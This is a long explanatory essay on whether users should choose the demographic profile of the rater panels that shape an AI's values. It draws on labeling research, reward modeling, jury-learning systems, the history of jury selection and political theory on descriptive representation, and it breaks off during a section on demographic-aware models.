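# Should users choose the demographic profile of the people who set their AI's values?

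## How people's judgments become an AI's values, and how juries are chosen

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude get part of their behavior from people's judgments. Some people label comments as offensive or harmless, some compare two answers and mark the better one, and some write principles. Developers then train the system to agree with these judgments. A value source is a person, or a simulated person, whose judgments an AI system is trained or told to follow. A panel is the group of value sources whose combined judgment determines an output. Developers can ask these people for their race, sex, age, religion and politics, so they could let someone choose a panel by those traits. For example, a conservative Christian could ask for an assistant that follows conservative Christians. Identity matching means choosing value sources because they share the user's demographic traits.

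For generations, American trial lawyers have used a person's age, race or occupation to guess how that person would vote on a jury. Judges have made rules about the practice and researchers have measured its effects, so jury selection is the obvious precedent, though an imperfect one, for using demographics to choose who sets an AI's values.

### From a rater's click to a model's behavior

The simplest way for people's judgments to shape an AI's values is through labels. A rater, someone paid to label or compare AI outputs or online content, reads a comment and answers a question such as whether it is offensive. Most such tasks use only three to five raters per item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). When the raters disagree, the developer usually treats the majority's answer as correct and trains a model on it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues,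 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and found that majority voting is still standard practice.

A vote can hide disagreement between groups of raters. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to judge comments on cable news videos on YouTube. One comment began "More fear-mongering. only .006% of people die of covid" and added that Russia had no reason to lie about its death total. It contained no profanity. The Democratic raters as a group marked it offensive, and the Republican raters did not.

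The "correct" label for that comment depends on who happened to take the job. In a pilot round, before the researchers set any political quota, 117 people signed up, of whom 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. If, hypothetically, 70% of Democrats, 30% of Republicans and half of Independents found a comment offensive, a pool with the pilot's make-up would call it offensive by 59% to 41%. If the Democratic and Republican shares of the pool were swapped, the result would flip to 41% against 59%, although nobody had changed their mind. With equal numbers from each party, the vote would be a tie. Weerasooriya and colleagues then chose the panel's make-up explicitly, reserving at least six of the twenty places on every item for each political group.

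Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Jury Learning* about a much larger collection of 107,620 social media comments, each labeled by five raters. When the labels are reduced to a yes-or-no judgment of toxicity, the raters disagree with one another 35.9% of the time. Gordon and colleagues found that the group behind each label, which they call the "implicit jury", was on average 74% White. A majority vote among a random sample of the public could arguably represent the public's view, but people who sign up for piecework online are not a random sample.

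Even with a perfectly representative pool of raters, a majority vote would discard the judgments of a large minority. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, discuss a post aimed at Canadians that 43% of its raters found offensive. The majority label is "not offensive", and a model trained only on that label can't learn that 43% disagreed.

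Chatbot answers rarely fit a yes-or-no label, so developers often collect comparisons instead. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave an early and clear account of the method, which they used at OpenAI to teach a model to summarize Reddit posts. Human labelers saw two summaries of a post and picked the better one. From 64,832 such comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives any summary a score r, so that the probability of a labeler preferring A to B is

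P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizing model to produce high-scoring text, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for differing too much from the model they started with.

This can amplify the majority's preference. If 60% of labelers prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that strikes the ideal balance between score and penalty multiplies its original odds of producing A rather than B by e^(0.41/β). If β = 0.1 and the model at first produced both equally often, the odds become about 58 to 1, so a 60–40 split among labelers becomes a 98–2 split in what users read. Real training never reaches this ideal exactly, and a different β gives a different figure, but the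 majority's preference is amplified whenever the penalty is small.

Stiennon and colleagues also chose their panel carefully, though not by demographics. They hired labelers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, trained them to agree with the researchers and monitored how often they did. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labelers were therefore applying the researchers' taste. This is sensible quality control for summaries of Reddit posts, but the same procedure would pass on the researchers' morals if it were applied to questions about abortion or religion.

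Written principles are the most visible source of values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a long document about how its model Claude should behave, and it describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model. During training, Claude uses these principles to critique and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026), and so relies less on human feedback. Anthropic also uses the text to generate training data and rank responses (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026), which raters would otherwise do. Dozens of people have contributed text to OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, through an internal process open to all staff (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In both cases, the people who set the values are largely the company's own employees.

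Members of the public can write principles too. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on principles gathered from the public with one trained on a developer's principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. In OpenAI's more limited *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of contested prompts. The company then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, defer or drop.

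The voting problem remains when people put their values into words. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published criteria for good answers written by the same participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The team also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which left out both of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the participant pool.

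### Who picks the people, and how

Someone who wants a particular kind of panel can recruit it, but recruiting is slow and expensive, and the panel can still end up unbalanced. For the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of American raters in twelve groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories, and they had every rater judge all 350 chatbot conversations. They recruited 123 people and later removed 19 for careless work. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest age band and only 27 in the oldest. The advantage of recruiting is that real people read the actual item and can judge it in ways that whoever hired them didn't expect.

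A cheaper option is to reweight the people already in a dataset, counting some more heavily than others. Gordon and colleagues' jury learning system applies this principle by predicting how raters with specified traits would vote on a new comment. But reweighting can't add people who never took part, and the number of available raters shrinks quickly as a group is defined more narrowly. In one of Gordon and colleagues' test sets, 54 of the 11,262 raters were Hispanic conservative men.

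The cheapest option is to simulate the panel with a language model, which predicts a person's judgment from a description of that person. Wang and colleagues tested this on the post about Canadians. Without a description of the rater, their model estimated that 10% of people would find the post offensive. When they gave the model a Canadian rater's profile and had it reason about that profile, the estimate rose to 40%, close to the true figure, and the model correctly predicted that this rater would object. They also warn that such reasoning can rely on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offense.

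That success was not typical. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding a demographic profile raised models' accuracy at predicting individual raters' judgments from 58.7% to 58.9% at best, averaged over nine models and three datasets. Guessing would score 50%. Past ratings may predict a person's judgments better than a profile does, but so far not by much. In tests of *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a method that shows a model between one and eight of a rater's earlier judgments, the predictions matched the rater's own labels on harmlessness 49% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing that rater's most common label. On helpfulness, the method scored 53%, compared with 46%. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) tested traits including race, religion, education and parental status, and found that adding more attributes could reduce agreement with human raters.

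Who does the choosing matters just as much. It could be the developer that builds the model, the deployer (a company or public body that puts the model to use) or the user. Developers already rank these parties. OpenAI's instructions take priority over those of deployers, which it calls "developers" because they build products on its models, and deployers' instructions take priority over those of users. Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a deployer or user can change, including tone and point of view. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic similarly distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models and end users. None of this yet lets anyone choose a panel, but OpenAI's 2025 post on public input anticipates "multiple defaults, each reflecting different perspectives and value systems", which could easily be offered as a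 menu.

The choice of a panel may affect only the person who makes it, or it may affect many others. A user who picks a panel to answer a private question about divorce can ignore the answer, but a forum moderator who picks one for the toxicity filter decides what everyone else may post. Jury learning was designed for machine-learning practitioners and moderators, whose choices affect other people.

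### How a US court forms a jury

According to U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process*, each federal court draws names at random from state voter lists. If those lists do not provide a representative cross-section of the community, the court adds others, such as lists of licensed drivers. The people drawn fill out a questionnaire about whether they qualify, and those who answer a summons to court form the jury pool.

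For a particular trial, a group from the pool goes to the courtroom for questioning, known as voir dire. The judge usually leads it in federal courts, while the lawyers do in many state courts. The questions are meant to reveal opinions or experiences that would keep a person from judging the case fairly. If the judge finds that someone cannot be impartial, that person is removed, which is called a strike for cause. San Juan County's *Jury Selection*, a guide for jurors in Washington State, gives the example of a drunk-driving trial in which the defense could ask the judge to excuse a juror who had once been hit by a drunk driver and was still angry about it. The number of strikes for cause is unlimited.

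Each side also has a fixed number of peremptory strikes, which let it remove potential jurors without giving a reason. In most federal felony trials, the prosecution has six and the defense ten. Lawyers use these strikes to act on hunches about what kind of person will favor them, although the law forbids strikes based on race or sex.

The remaining people hear the evidence. The judge tells them what the law is, and they decide what happened. For instance, if the law requires that a defendant knew of the crime, the judge says so, and the jury decides whether this defendant knew. The jurors discuss the case in private, and in a serious criminal case they must be unanimous to convict.

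### Where the comparison holds, and where it breaks

In both settings, a small group settles a question on which reasonable people differ, and somebody filters the group before it decides. Some of the steps match. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 careless raters, roughly as a judge dismisses jurors for cause. But AI raters, unlike jurors, are mostly not summoned at random. The pool can be whoever logged in first, which no court would accept for a jury.

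The biggest difference is that a litigant can remove jurors but cannot pick them. Suppose 28 people remain after the strikes for cause, and seven of them are under thirty. That is just enough people to seat twelve jurors after the defense uses its ten peremptory strikes and the prosecution uses its six. A random draw would seat three young jurors on average. If the defense lawyer uses all ten strikes on older people and the prosecutor ignores age, the average rises to between four and five. An AI user who picks a panel of twelve by age can make every member someone under thirty.

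The opposing lawyer also affects who ends up on the jury. If the prosecutor in that example wants older jurors and uses six strikes on young ones, one young juror is left. Each lawyer can counter the other's guesses about jurors, and a judge supervises them both. Neither a chatbot user nor a moderator setting up a filter has an opponent.

A jury's verdict can send a defendant to prison or make one party pay another, so each side's influence over the jury is influence over someone else's fate. That is a strong reason to restrict this influence, but it mostly disappears when a user picks a panel for personal advice. It applies again when an employer, a school or a platform picks the panel and other people must accept the outcome. In those cases the jury is a close precedent, and the lack of an opposing side is a real defect.

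Jurors also have a narrower job than raters. They apply a law that the judge gives them, whereas a rater judging whether a comment is offensive often also decides what counts as offensive. Unlike jurors, raters normally vote without hearing each other's reasons. A jury disbands after one case, but once a panel's judgments are used to train a reward model, they continue to affect answers to questions the panel never saw.

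Whether AI users should be able to choose a panel's demographic profile, a power litigants lack, therefore depends on three questions. How well do race, sex, age, religion and politics predict a person's moral judgments? Is a panel that matches the user more legitimate, or only more biased in the user's favor? And where should this choice be forbidden?

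## Arguments for and against being judged by one's own group

Descriptive representation means having representatives who share one's social characteristics, as when Black legislators represent Black voters or farmers represent farmers. Political theorists have argued about it for decades, mostly with parliaments in mind. Their arguments also apply to value sources, because a panel's members make judgments on behalf of people outside it.

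Two imaginary users help test these arguments. A 68-year-old widow privately asks an AI assistant whether to move in with her son's family, and wants the answer to follow the judgment of women her age. A manager uses an AI to decide which messages between employees count as harassment, and wants it to follow the judgment of men like himself.

### Why shared experience might matter

The British political theorist Anne Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, distinguishes a "politics of ideas" from a "politics of presence". In a politics of ideas, an assembly is fair if its members hold the same mix of opinions as the voters. Phillips thinks that fair representation also requires the presence of groups that have long had little power. Her argument, put as premises and conclusions, is roughly this:

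1. Voters want representatives to use their own judgment as well as to carry out a program agreed in advance.
2. Judgment depends on knowledge, and a person's knowledge depends partly on experience.
3. Women, ethnic minorities and some other groups have had different experiences, because others have held power over them.
4. Therefore, an assembly drawn almost entirely from one group will probably make skewed decisions.
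5. Therefore, the assembly should include members of the excluded groups, roughly in proportion to their numbers.

Phillips accepts that outsiders can be knowledgeable and trustworthy. She finds it plausible that an agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests, but much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives, because a perspective belongs to someone who sees things from a particular position.

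Phillips says that representatives' race and sex would hardly matter if they only carried out agreed programs. Similarly, a rater's experience matters less when the rater follows a detailed rulebook than when the rater decides what counts as offensive. A company with strict instructions should therefore worry less about who its raters are and more about who writes the instructions.

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) defends descriptive representation more conditionally. She argues that it has drawbacks, which are most worth accepting in four situations.

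One argument for being judged by one's own group is that mistrust between groups makes it hard for people to talk openly to a representative from the other group. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that Black constituents were more likely to contact a Black representative in Congress. But this benefit depends on the group. When Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women, she found that they were no more likely to contact a female representative.

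Another situation involves what Mansbridge calls "uncrystallized" interests, issues so new that parties and candidates have not taken positions on them. In 1993, the US Senate was about to renew a design patent for an emblem that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, noticed it, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. Voters could not have asked her about this during her campaign, but her background made her reaction fairly predictable.

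The other two situations concern a group's standing in society. If people once considered a group unfit to rule, seeing its members in office can change that belief. If a group doubts that the government has a right to decide for it, its members may accept decisions more readily when people like them took part. Experiments can test whether they do.

Some of these arguments support the widow. She may not know what to ask, and women who have lived with their adult children could raise problems that a younger panel would miss, such as becoming the family's unpaid babysitter. She may also distrust advice that reflects the views of young technology workers. But her private conversation can't change how society sees older women, because nobody else reads it.

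Phillips and Mansbridge give the manager no support. If men like him already run the company, the two writers' arguments favor adding women and junior staff to the panel.

The widow wants a panel that contains only her own group, but Phillips and Mansbridge defend only a group's place in a mixed assembly. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) distinguishes three standards of diversity. Suppose that 40% of a population belongs to one ethnic group and 20% to each of three others. The "egalitarian" standard favors balance, so the most diverse panel has a quarter of its members from each group. The "representative" standard favors a match with the population, so the most diverse panel is split 40–20–20–20. By the "normic" standard, a panel is more diverse the more its members differ from the dominant group. A panel drawn entirely from one group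 fails the first two standards and can meet the third only if that group is marginalized.

Mansbridge argues that descriptive representation matters far more for deliberation than for adding up votes. Moseley-Braun succeeded because senators listened to her, and she would have lost if they had voted without discussion. Raters on AI panels usually vote without discussion, so a minority group can win only if its members outnumber the other raters. That makes a fully matched panel look more necessary than it would be if the raters could talk to one another.

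### Choosing an adviser as one chooses a friend

The widow also has a simpler argument. She may ask her older sister for advice instead of her nephew without explaining why. Nobody has a right to be her adviser, and she can ignore whatever her sister says. If she may choose human advisers by age and sex, it seems she may choose the people who set her AI's values in the same way.

A woman of 68 would be free to ask other women her age for advice even if their advice were worse. No study of raters could refute this argument, which makes it the most robust one for matching in private use.

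The comparison with friendship is imperfect, though. The widow's sister knows her, and the widow trusts her sister as an individual. A panel consists of strangers whom a company has sorted by age and sex, or of a language model's guesses about such strangers. The widow is free to consult a panel, but she shouldn't expect from it what she would get from a friend.

The manager can't use this argument, because his employees never agreed to let his friends decide what counts as harassment. He may still ask those friends for advice about his own marriage.

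Choosing by religion or politics is somewhat different from choosing by race, sex or age. A Catholic who asks for a Catholic panel is largely choosing a set of beliefs, so the choice belongs to Phillips's politics of ideas. The user could instead ask the assistant to answer according to Catholic teaching. A panel would add something only if the user wanted to know how ordinary Catholics judge a question, which may differ from what the Church teaches.

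### Resemblance is not the same as acting for someone

The classic objection to descriptive representation comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which separates "standing for" people from "acting for" them. A portrait can stand for someone by resembling them, but it can't act on their behalf. People need a political representative to act in their interest, and resemblance alone does not provide that. Pitkin wrote that a purely descriptive idea of representation leaves "no room" for "leadership, initiative or creative action".

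There is some evidence that legislators do not always see themselves as acting for their own group. In the 1970s Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire, which had the highest percentage of women legislators of any state. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers, most of whom did not see themselves as acting for women. Mansbridge, who reports this study, accepts that people should judge descriptive representation mainly by whether it serves their interests. She replies that Pitkin mostly attacked one version of it, an assembly that is a random sample of the population. Adding members of an excluded group to an elected assembly need not make it less skilled. Mansbridge also notes that women legislators have usually been the ones to raise issues such as sexual harassment and rape in marriage.

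Pitkin's objection is stronger against an AI panel than against a legislature. A 68-year-old rater who compares two answers for pay has never heard of the widow and has no duty to her. Age and sex are also a rough way to find people who can judge her situation. Mansbridge counts shared experience as a descriptive trait, so the widow could instead ask for people who have moved in with their adult children. Some of them would be men, and they would probably know more about her problem than a 68-year-old woman who lives alone.

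Resemblance can also weaken accountability. Mansbridge quotes a Black member of Congress who told the political scientist Carol Swain about Black voters' "shameless loyalty to their incumbents", which freed him from their scrutiny. The widow might likewise check an answer less carefully if the assistant tells her it reflects the views of women like her.

Phillips also acknowledges that representatives elected by their own group are accountable to it but may speak only about its concerns. Group members whom a party selects as candidates can speak about everything but owe the group nothing in particular. In the 1997 British election, the share of women in the House of Commons doubled from about 9% to 18%, largely because the Labour Party had favored women in selecting candidates. When the Labour government then cut special benefits for single parents, the new members had no clear mandate to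 oppose the cut as women, since voters had elected them as Labour candidates. A matched AI panel has even weaker ties to its group, because older women, for example, did not vote for the raters who represent them.

### Treating people as samples of a group

Mansbridge considers essentialism the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by demographic trait. Essentialism is the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity that nobody outside it can have. If only women can represent women, then any woman can represent all women, whatever their class, race or politics. It also seems to follow that women can't represent men, a claim people have long used to justify keeping women out of office.

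Simple arithmetic shows when this assumption causes harm. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would approve of an answer. A large panel of women would approve it by majority vote, agreeing with 55% of women. A panel with equal numbers of women and men would tie, and a coin toss to break the tie would agree with 50% of women on average. Matching the panel to women therefore gains them five percentage points of agreement, but the panel still contradicts 45% of them. If the figures were 90% and 10%, matching would gain forty points. If they were 80% and 60%, it would gain nothing, because both panels would approve. Matching by a trait helps only when the groups' majorities disagree, and it helps most when each group is nearly unanimous.

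Phillips and Mansbridge both reply to the charge of essentialism. Phillips argues that if we stop sorting people into groups, we can no longer see or correct disadvantages that affect them as groups. She would consider a trait only where power has turned it into a source of disadvantage. Religion therefore matters for fair representation in Northern Ireland, where it coincides with the main political divide, but much less in the rest of the United Kingdom. Mansbridge bases her case on a group's history rather than its nature, and she prefers temporary arrangements to permanent quotas.

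These replies justify correcting a panel that has left people out, but they give little support to a permanent option for any user to choose a group such as "women over 65". That option is useful only if the category predicts what its members think, which Phillips and Mansbridge try to avoid assuming.

The widow would bear most of the harm from her choice, since she may get a stereotyped answer, but the manager's choice would mostly harm other people. If he picks men because he expects them to tolerate crude jokes, he is stereotyping the panel and using that stereotype to decide his employees' complaints. The US ban on striking jurors by race or sex targets similar assumptions.

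### Impartiality and the half-foreign jury

People who decide a dispute should be impartial, and someone whom one side picked for resembling it will probably favor that side. This is an objection to the manager's panel but hardly to the widow's.

Defenders of matching sometimes answer that everyone has a right to a jury of their peers. But in Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215, "peers" referred to rank, not to similar background in general. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts explained in *Commonwealth v. Acen* (1986) that the barons wanted to be judged by men of their own rank because John had been using tribunals full of his own nominees. Five centuries later, the English jurist William Blackstone, in his *Commentaries*, valued the jury as a barrier against partial judges appointed by the Crown. In both cases the purpose was to stop a powerful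 party from choosing the deciders, and the manager wants to choose them.

England once matched jurors to the parties in a dispute. A foreigner could ask for a mixed jury, or jury *de medietate linguae* ("of the half tongue"), made up half of local people and half of foreigners. *Fenians, Foreigners and Jury Trials in Ireland, 1865-70* (Howlin, 2010) traces the practice to the treatment of Jews in medieval England. In 1190 Richard I granted a charter under which a Christian or a Jew who brought a claim against the other needed a witness from each community. He had a financial motive as well as a concern for fairness, because kings taxed Jewish moneylenders heavily and did not want biased courts to hand their property to Christians. After Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290, foreign merchants became the Crown's main lenders and had a similar privilege.

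Under a statute of 1353, foreigners tried merchants' cases if both parties were foreign, and locals ("denizens") tried them if both were local. Each group supplied half the jury only when a foreigner faced a local. A year later, Parliament extended the mixed jury to all foreigners, even when the king was a party.

This rule suggests why only half the jury was foreign. A jury drawn entirely from either side might favor its own party. Six jurors from each side gave neither party an advantage, and the jury as a whole knew both sides' customs.

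Foreigners' half share of the jury also did not depend on how many of them lived nearby. Fukurai, in *Embracing Affirmative Jury Selection for Racial Fairness*, considers this essential, because ordinary selection gives a small and unpopular minority little protection. If foreigners had been eligible for ordinary juries and had made up 5% of the people available, a random jury of twelve would have had no foreign member 54% of the time. Fukurai wants to revive the idea for racial minorities in American courts. He also describes a more modest version with at least three minority jurors out of twelve, since research suggests that one or two usually give in to the majority.

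The foreigners on a mixed jury often came from a different country than the defendant. In 1865 a court in Cork tried John McCafferty, an American member of the Fenians, an Irish nationalist movement. The foreigners on his jury included a Swiss watchmaker, a French professor and an Italian hatter. They were outsiders like him, which was enough if the aim was to dilute local prejudice. Not every foreign defendant wanted a mixed jury. Simon Bernard, a French refugee tried in London in 1858 over an attempt to kill Napoleon III, chose twelve Englishmen, who acquitted him. He may well have thought that Frenchmen would be harder on a man accused of helping to attack their emperor.

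Parliament abolished the mixed jury in 1870, when it allowed foreigners to serve on ordinary juries. In *Acen*, two defendants asked the Massachusetts court to recognize a right to a mixed jury, and the court refused.

The old rule would do very little for the manager, because it matched jurors to the two parties, and he is neither the employee who complained nor the one who sent the message. If a young woman complained about an older man, the rule would suggest a panel split evenly between young women and older men. The panel would also have to discuss the case or have some way to break ties, because its vote could split six to six.

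### Which premises evidence can settle

Whether the widow is free to choose her advisers, and whether the manager owes his employees an impartial panel, are moral questions that no experiment can answer. But most of the arguments also depend on factual premises:

1. Race, sex, age, religion and politics predict moral judgments. Rating data can test this by comparing the differences between groups with the differences inside them.
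2. Deciders favor people who resemble them. Mock trials can vary the traits of jurors and defendants while keeping the evidence the same.
3. Changing who sits on a panel changes its decisions. Court records can show this where chance or a new rule altered the make-up of juries.
4. Shared experience gives people relevant knowledge that others lack. Researchers would need to compare the quality of matched and unmatched panels' decisions, and not just how often the panels agree with the user.
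5. People accept a decision more readily if members of their group took part in it. Surveys and experiments can vary a panel's composition and measure whether people accept an outcome that goes against them.
6. People check advice less carefully when it comes from their own group. An experiment could give users flawed advice, vary the group that it supposedly came from, and count how many users notice the flaw.

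## Systems that let someone choose the panel

A manager who wants men like himself to decide what counts as harassment could build that filter today with jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues. The system uses each rater's earlier labels to predict how that person would judge a new comment, then counts the predictions as votes, so the people on the panel never read the comment. Newer systems extend the idea from labels to whole answers, or replace the raters with a language model's imitation of them.

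### How jury learning works

Gordon and colleagues had to predict how each of the 17,280 raters in their dataset would score an unrated comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each rater had scored at least 20 comments and reported their gender, race, age, education and politics, whether they were a parent, and whether religion was important to them.

Netflix has a similar problem when it predicts whether a subscriber will like a film. But Netflix usually knows what other subscribers thought of the film, while a moderation system has to deal with new comments. Jury learning therefore has to work from the comment's wording. It turns three things into lists of numbers:

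1. The comment. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, gives similar numbers to similar texts.
2. The rater's groups. The system learns one list for "Black", another for "conservative" and so on, using the labels of everyone in the group. This helps when a person has rated only a few comments.
3. The individual rater. This list captures how the person differs from others with the same traits.

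A network designed for recommender systems combines the lists and predicts the score this rater would give. It could learn, for example, that a rater objects to insults about religion but doesn't mind swearing.

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on 5,000 comments held out from training. Its predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which predicts one score per comment for everybody. A version given the raters' traits but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from including each rater's identity. The average error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65, the largest improvement of any racial group, because the ordinary classifier had been least accurate for them.

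In jury learning, a trait determines who can sit on the panel, but each juror's predicted vote depends heavily on that person's own record. A conservative seat goes to a particular conservative, who may well disagree with another conservative.

### One comment before a twelve-seat panel

Suppose a moderator gives six seats to women and six to men. The system draws six women and six men at random from its raters and predicts a score for each. Say the women's scores, in whole numbers for simplicity, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the men's are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Eight of the twelve find the comment at least slightly toxic. The scores total 13, an average of 1.08. Gordon and colleagues count an average of 1 or more as toxic, so this panel would flag the comment.

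Six other women and six other men might not judge the comment toxic. The system therefore repeats the draw 100 times, averages each panel's scores and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. If the median is 0.95, the comment is not toxic, and the panel above was unusually strict. Using the median stops a few odd panels, or a few badly predicted raters, from deciding the outcome. It can't correct an error that affects most of a group, such as predicting too low a score for nearly every woman.

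The moderator also sees how often the panels agreed. In Gordon and colleagues' sample output, 85% of the panels called a comment toxic.

The system can then look for what Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict. If group k has p_k seats and a predicted score of s_k, the system looks for new seat numbers q_k that minimize

Σ (p_k − q_k)²

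while the seats still add up to twelve and the new average, Σ q_k s_k / 12, falls on the other side of 1. Suppose women's predicted score is 1.3 and men's is 0.6. Six women and six men average 0.95. Seven women and five men average 1.01, so giving one man's seat to a woman turns "not toxic" into "toxic".

This is useful to a moderator who wants to know whether a small change to the panel would change the verdict. It would be just as useful to someone who already wants a particular verdict, because it shows them which seats to change to get it. A trial lawyer has to guess how a different jury would have voted, but the manager could look it up.

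The make-up of the panel can also depend on the comment. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". This resembles the half-foreign jury, except that the English rule gave seats to both sides of a dispute, while this one gives them to the group under discussion, regardless of who wrote the tweet or complained about it.

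### What moderators did with it

Gordon and colleagues also studied what panels people would choose. They recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly from the chat platform Discord, and paid them $40 each. The moderators read sample comments, then filled twelve seats by gender, race and politics. The study was an online survey about an imaginary platform, although Gordon and colleagues call it a field study, and no real community used the panels. They analyzed only 16 panels because two moderators had misunderstood the "Other" category.

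The panels were far more diverse than the dataset. Their share of non-White raters was 2.9 times as high, up from about 26% of the dataset's implicit panel to roughly 75%, or nine seats out of twelve. The share of non-binary raters rose 31.5 times, but from a small base. Non-binary people can have made up no more than about 3% of the implicit panel, because a share can't exceed 100%.

Jury learning predicted the scores of the chosen raters with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier. The two methods classified 13.6% of comments differently. These tended to be the more contentious comments: two randomly chosen raters disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

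The 13.6% reflects a change in the prediction method as well as a change in who sits on the panel. For panels of ten raters taken straight from the dataset, jury learning had an average error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier, so it would presumably have reversed some verdicts even if the panel's make-up had stayed the same. Running jury learning with both the moderators' panels and the dataset's original mix would better isolate the effect of the panel's make-up.

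The moderators also did not choose panels that resembled themselves. Twelve of the 18 were White, nine were men and four were women, so panels that resembled them would have been mostly White, with more men than women. Four were non-binary, and some of them may have given seats to people like themselves. But when the researchers asked for reasons, 13 of the 16 mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Only one mentioned reducing the seats of groups that might harm minorities.

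This is encouraging evidence about volunteers who compose a panel for an imaginary community and know that researchers will read their answers. It is weak evidence about the manager, who has employees' complaints to deal with and his own view of what is funny. Jury learning does not require a fair panel. Gordon and colleagues warn that if someone selects racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, "the resulting model will be racist". They suggest that organizations publish their panels' make-up and let people object to it, as a lawyer can object in court when the other side removes a juror because of race. They also worry that a platform could blame the panel for decisions that are the platform's own responsibility.

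### From labels to whole answers

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) adapts the panel to assistants, which have to write answers rather than just score text for toxicity. A language model writes several candidate answers. Each panel member has a small reward model that ranks the answers as that person would, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Training a separate reward model for every person would be expensive, so Freedman's panel members share a few scoring dimensions and differ only in the weight they give to each. In the experiments there are six dimensions, all from a psychological questionnaire about morality: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Person n scores answer i as

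R_n(i) = w_n1 φ_1(i) + … + w_n6 φ_6(i),

where φ is how strongly the answer expresses a dimension and w is how much the person values it. Once the dimensions are fixed, the system can estimate someone's six weights from about 20 comparisons between answers.

Freedman tried this on invented raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. A typical 16th-century traditionalist has a weight of 1.2 for authority and −1.0 for equality, while a 21st-century progressive has −0.4 for authority and 1.2 for equality. An answer might strongly support authority (+2), somewhat oppose equality (−1) and be neutral on everything else. The traditionalist would score it 1.2 × 2 + (−1.0) × (−1) = 3.4, and the progressive would score it −0.4 × 2 + 1.2 × (−1) = −2.0.

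On a question about gender equality, panels from the three centuries chose three different answers. The voting rule mattered too, but mainly for mixed panels. Four voting rules produced the same winner in seven of nine cases when all 30 members came from one century, but on only one question out of three when the members came from all three centuries. Whoever chooses the voting rule for a mixed panel can therefore influence the result without changing the panel's members. Since Freedman made up the raters' values, the experiment shows that the system works, but not what real people would choose.

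*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) simulates citizens with a language model instead of using raters' labels. If a user asks for a male resident of California, the software finds a matching respondent in the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, and puts that person's demographics and political opinions into the model's instructions. The user can create a group of these simulated citizens and decide who reads whose replies. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a jury-learning panel as the special case in which the members work in parallel without sharing information.

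Letting panel members talk would answer part of Mansbridge's point that representation matters most in deliberation, provided that simulated citizens contribute what real ones would. The evidence that they do is indirect. In three experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues used simulated focus groups to help write texts for particular audiences, such as conservatives or liberals. Real members of those audiences preferred these texts to the model's ordinary output in 75% of trials. This result supports using simulated focus groups to tailor texts, but a text can appeal to conservatives without resembling anything they would have written.

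### Building demographic groups into the model

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), Xu, Derricks and colleagues tried to improve the predictions themselves. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a "mixture of experts". It contains several small networks, the experts, and a gate that picks two or three of them for each judgment based on the text, the rater and the rater's traits. An older rater's view of a rude email may pass through different networks than a younger rater's, whereas jury learning uses the same network for everyone.

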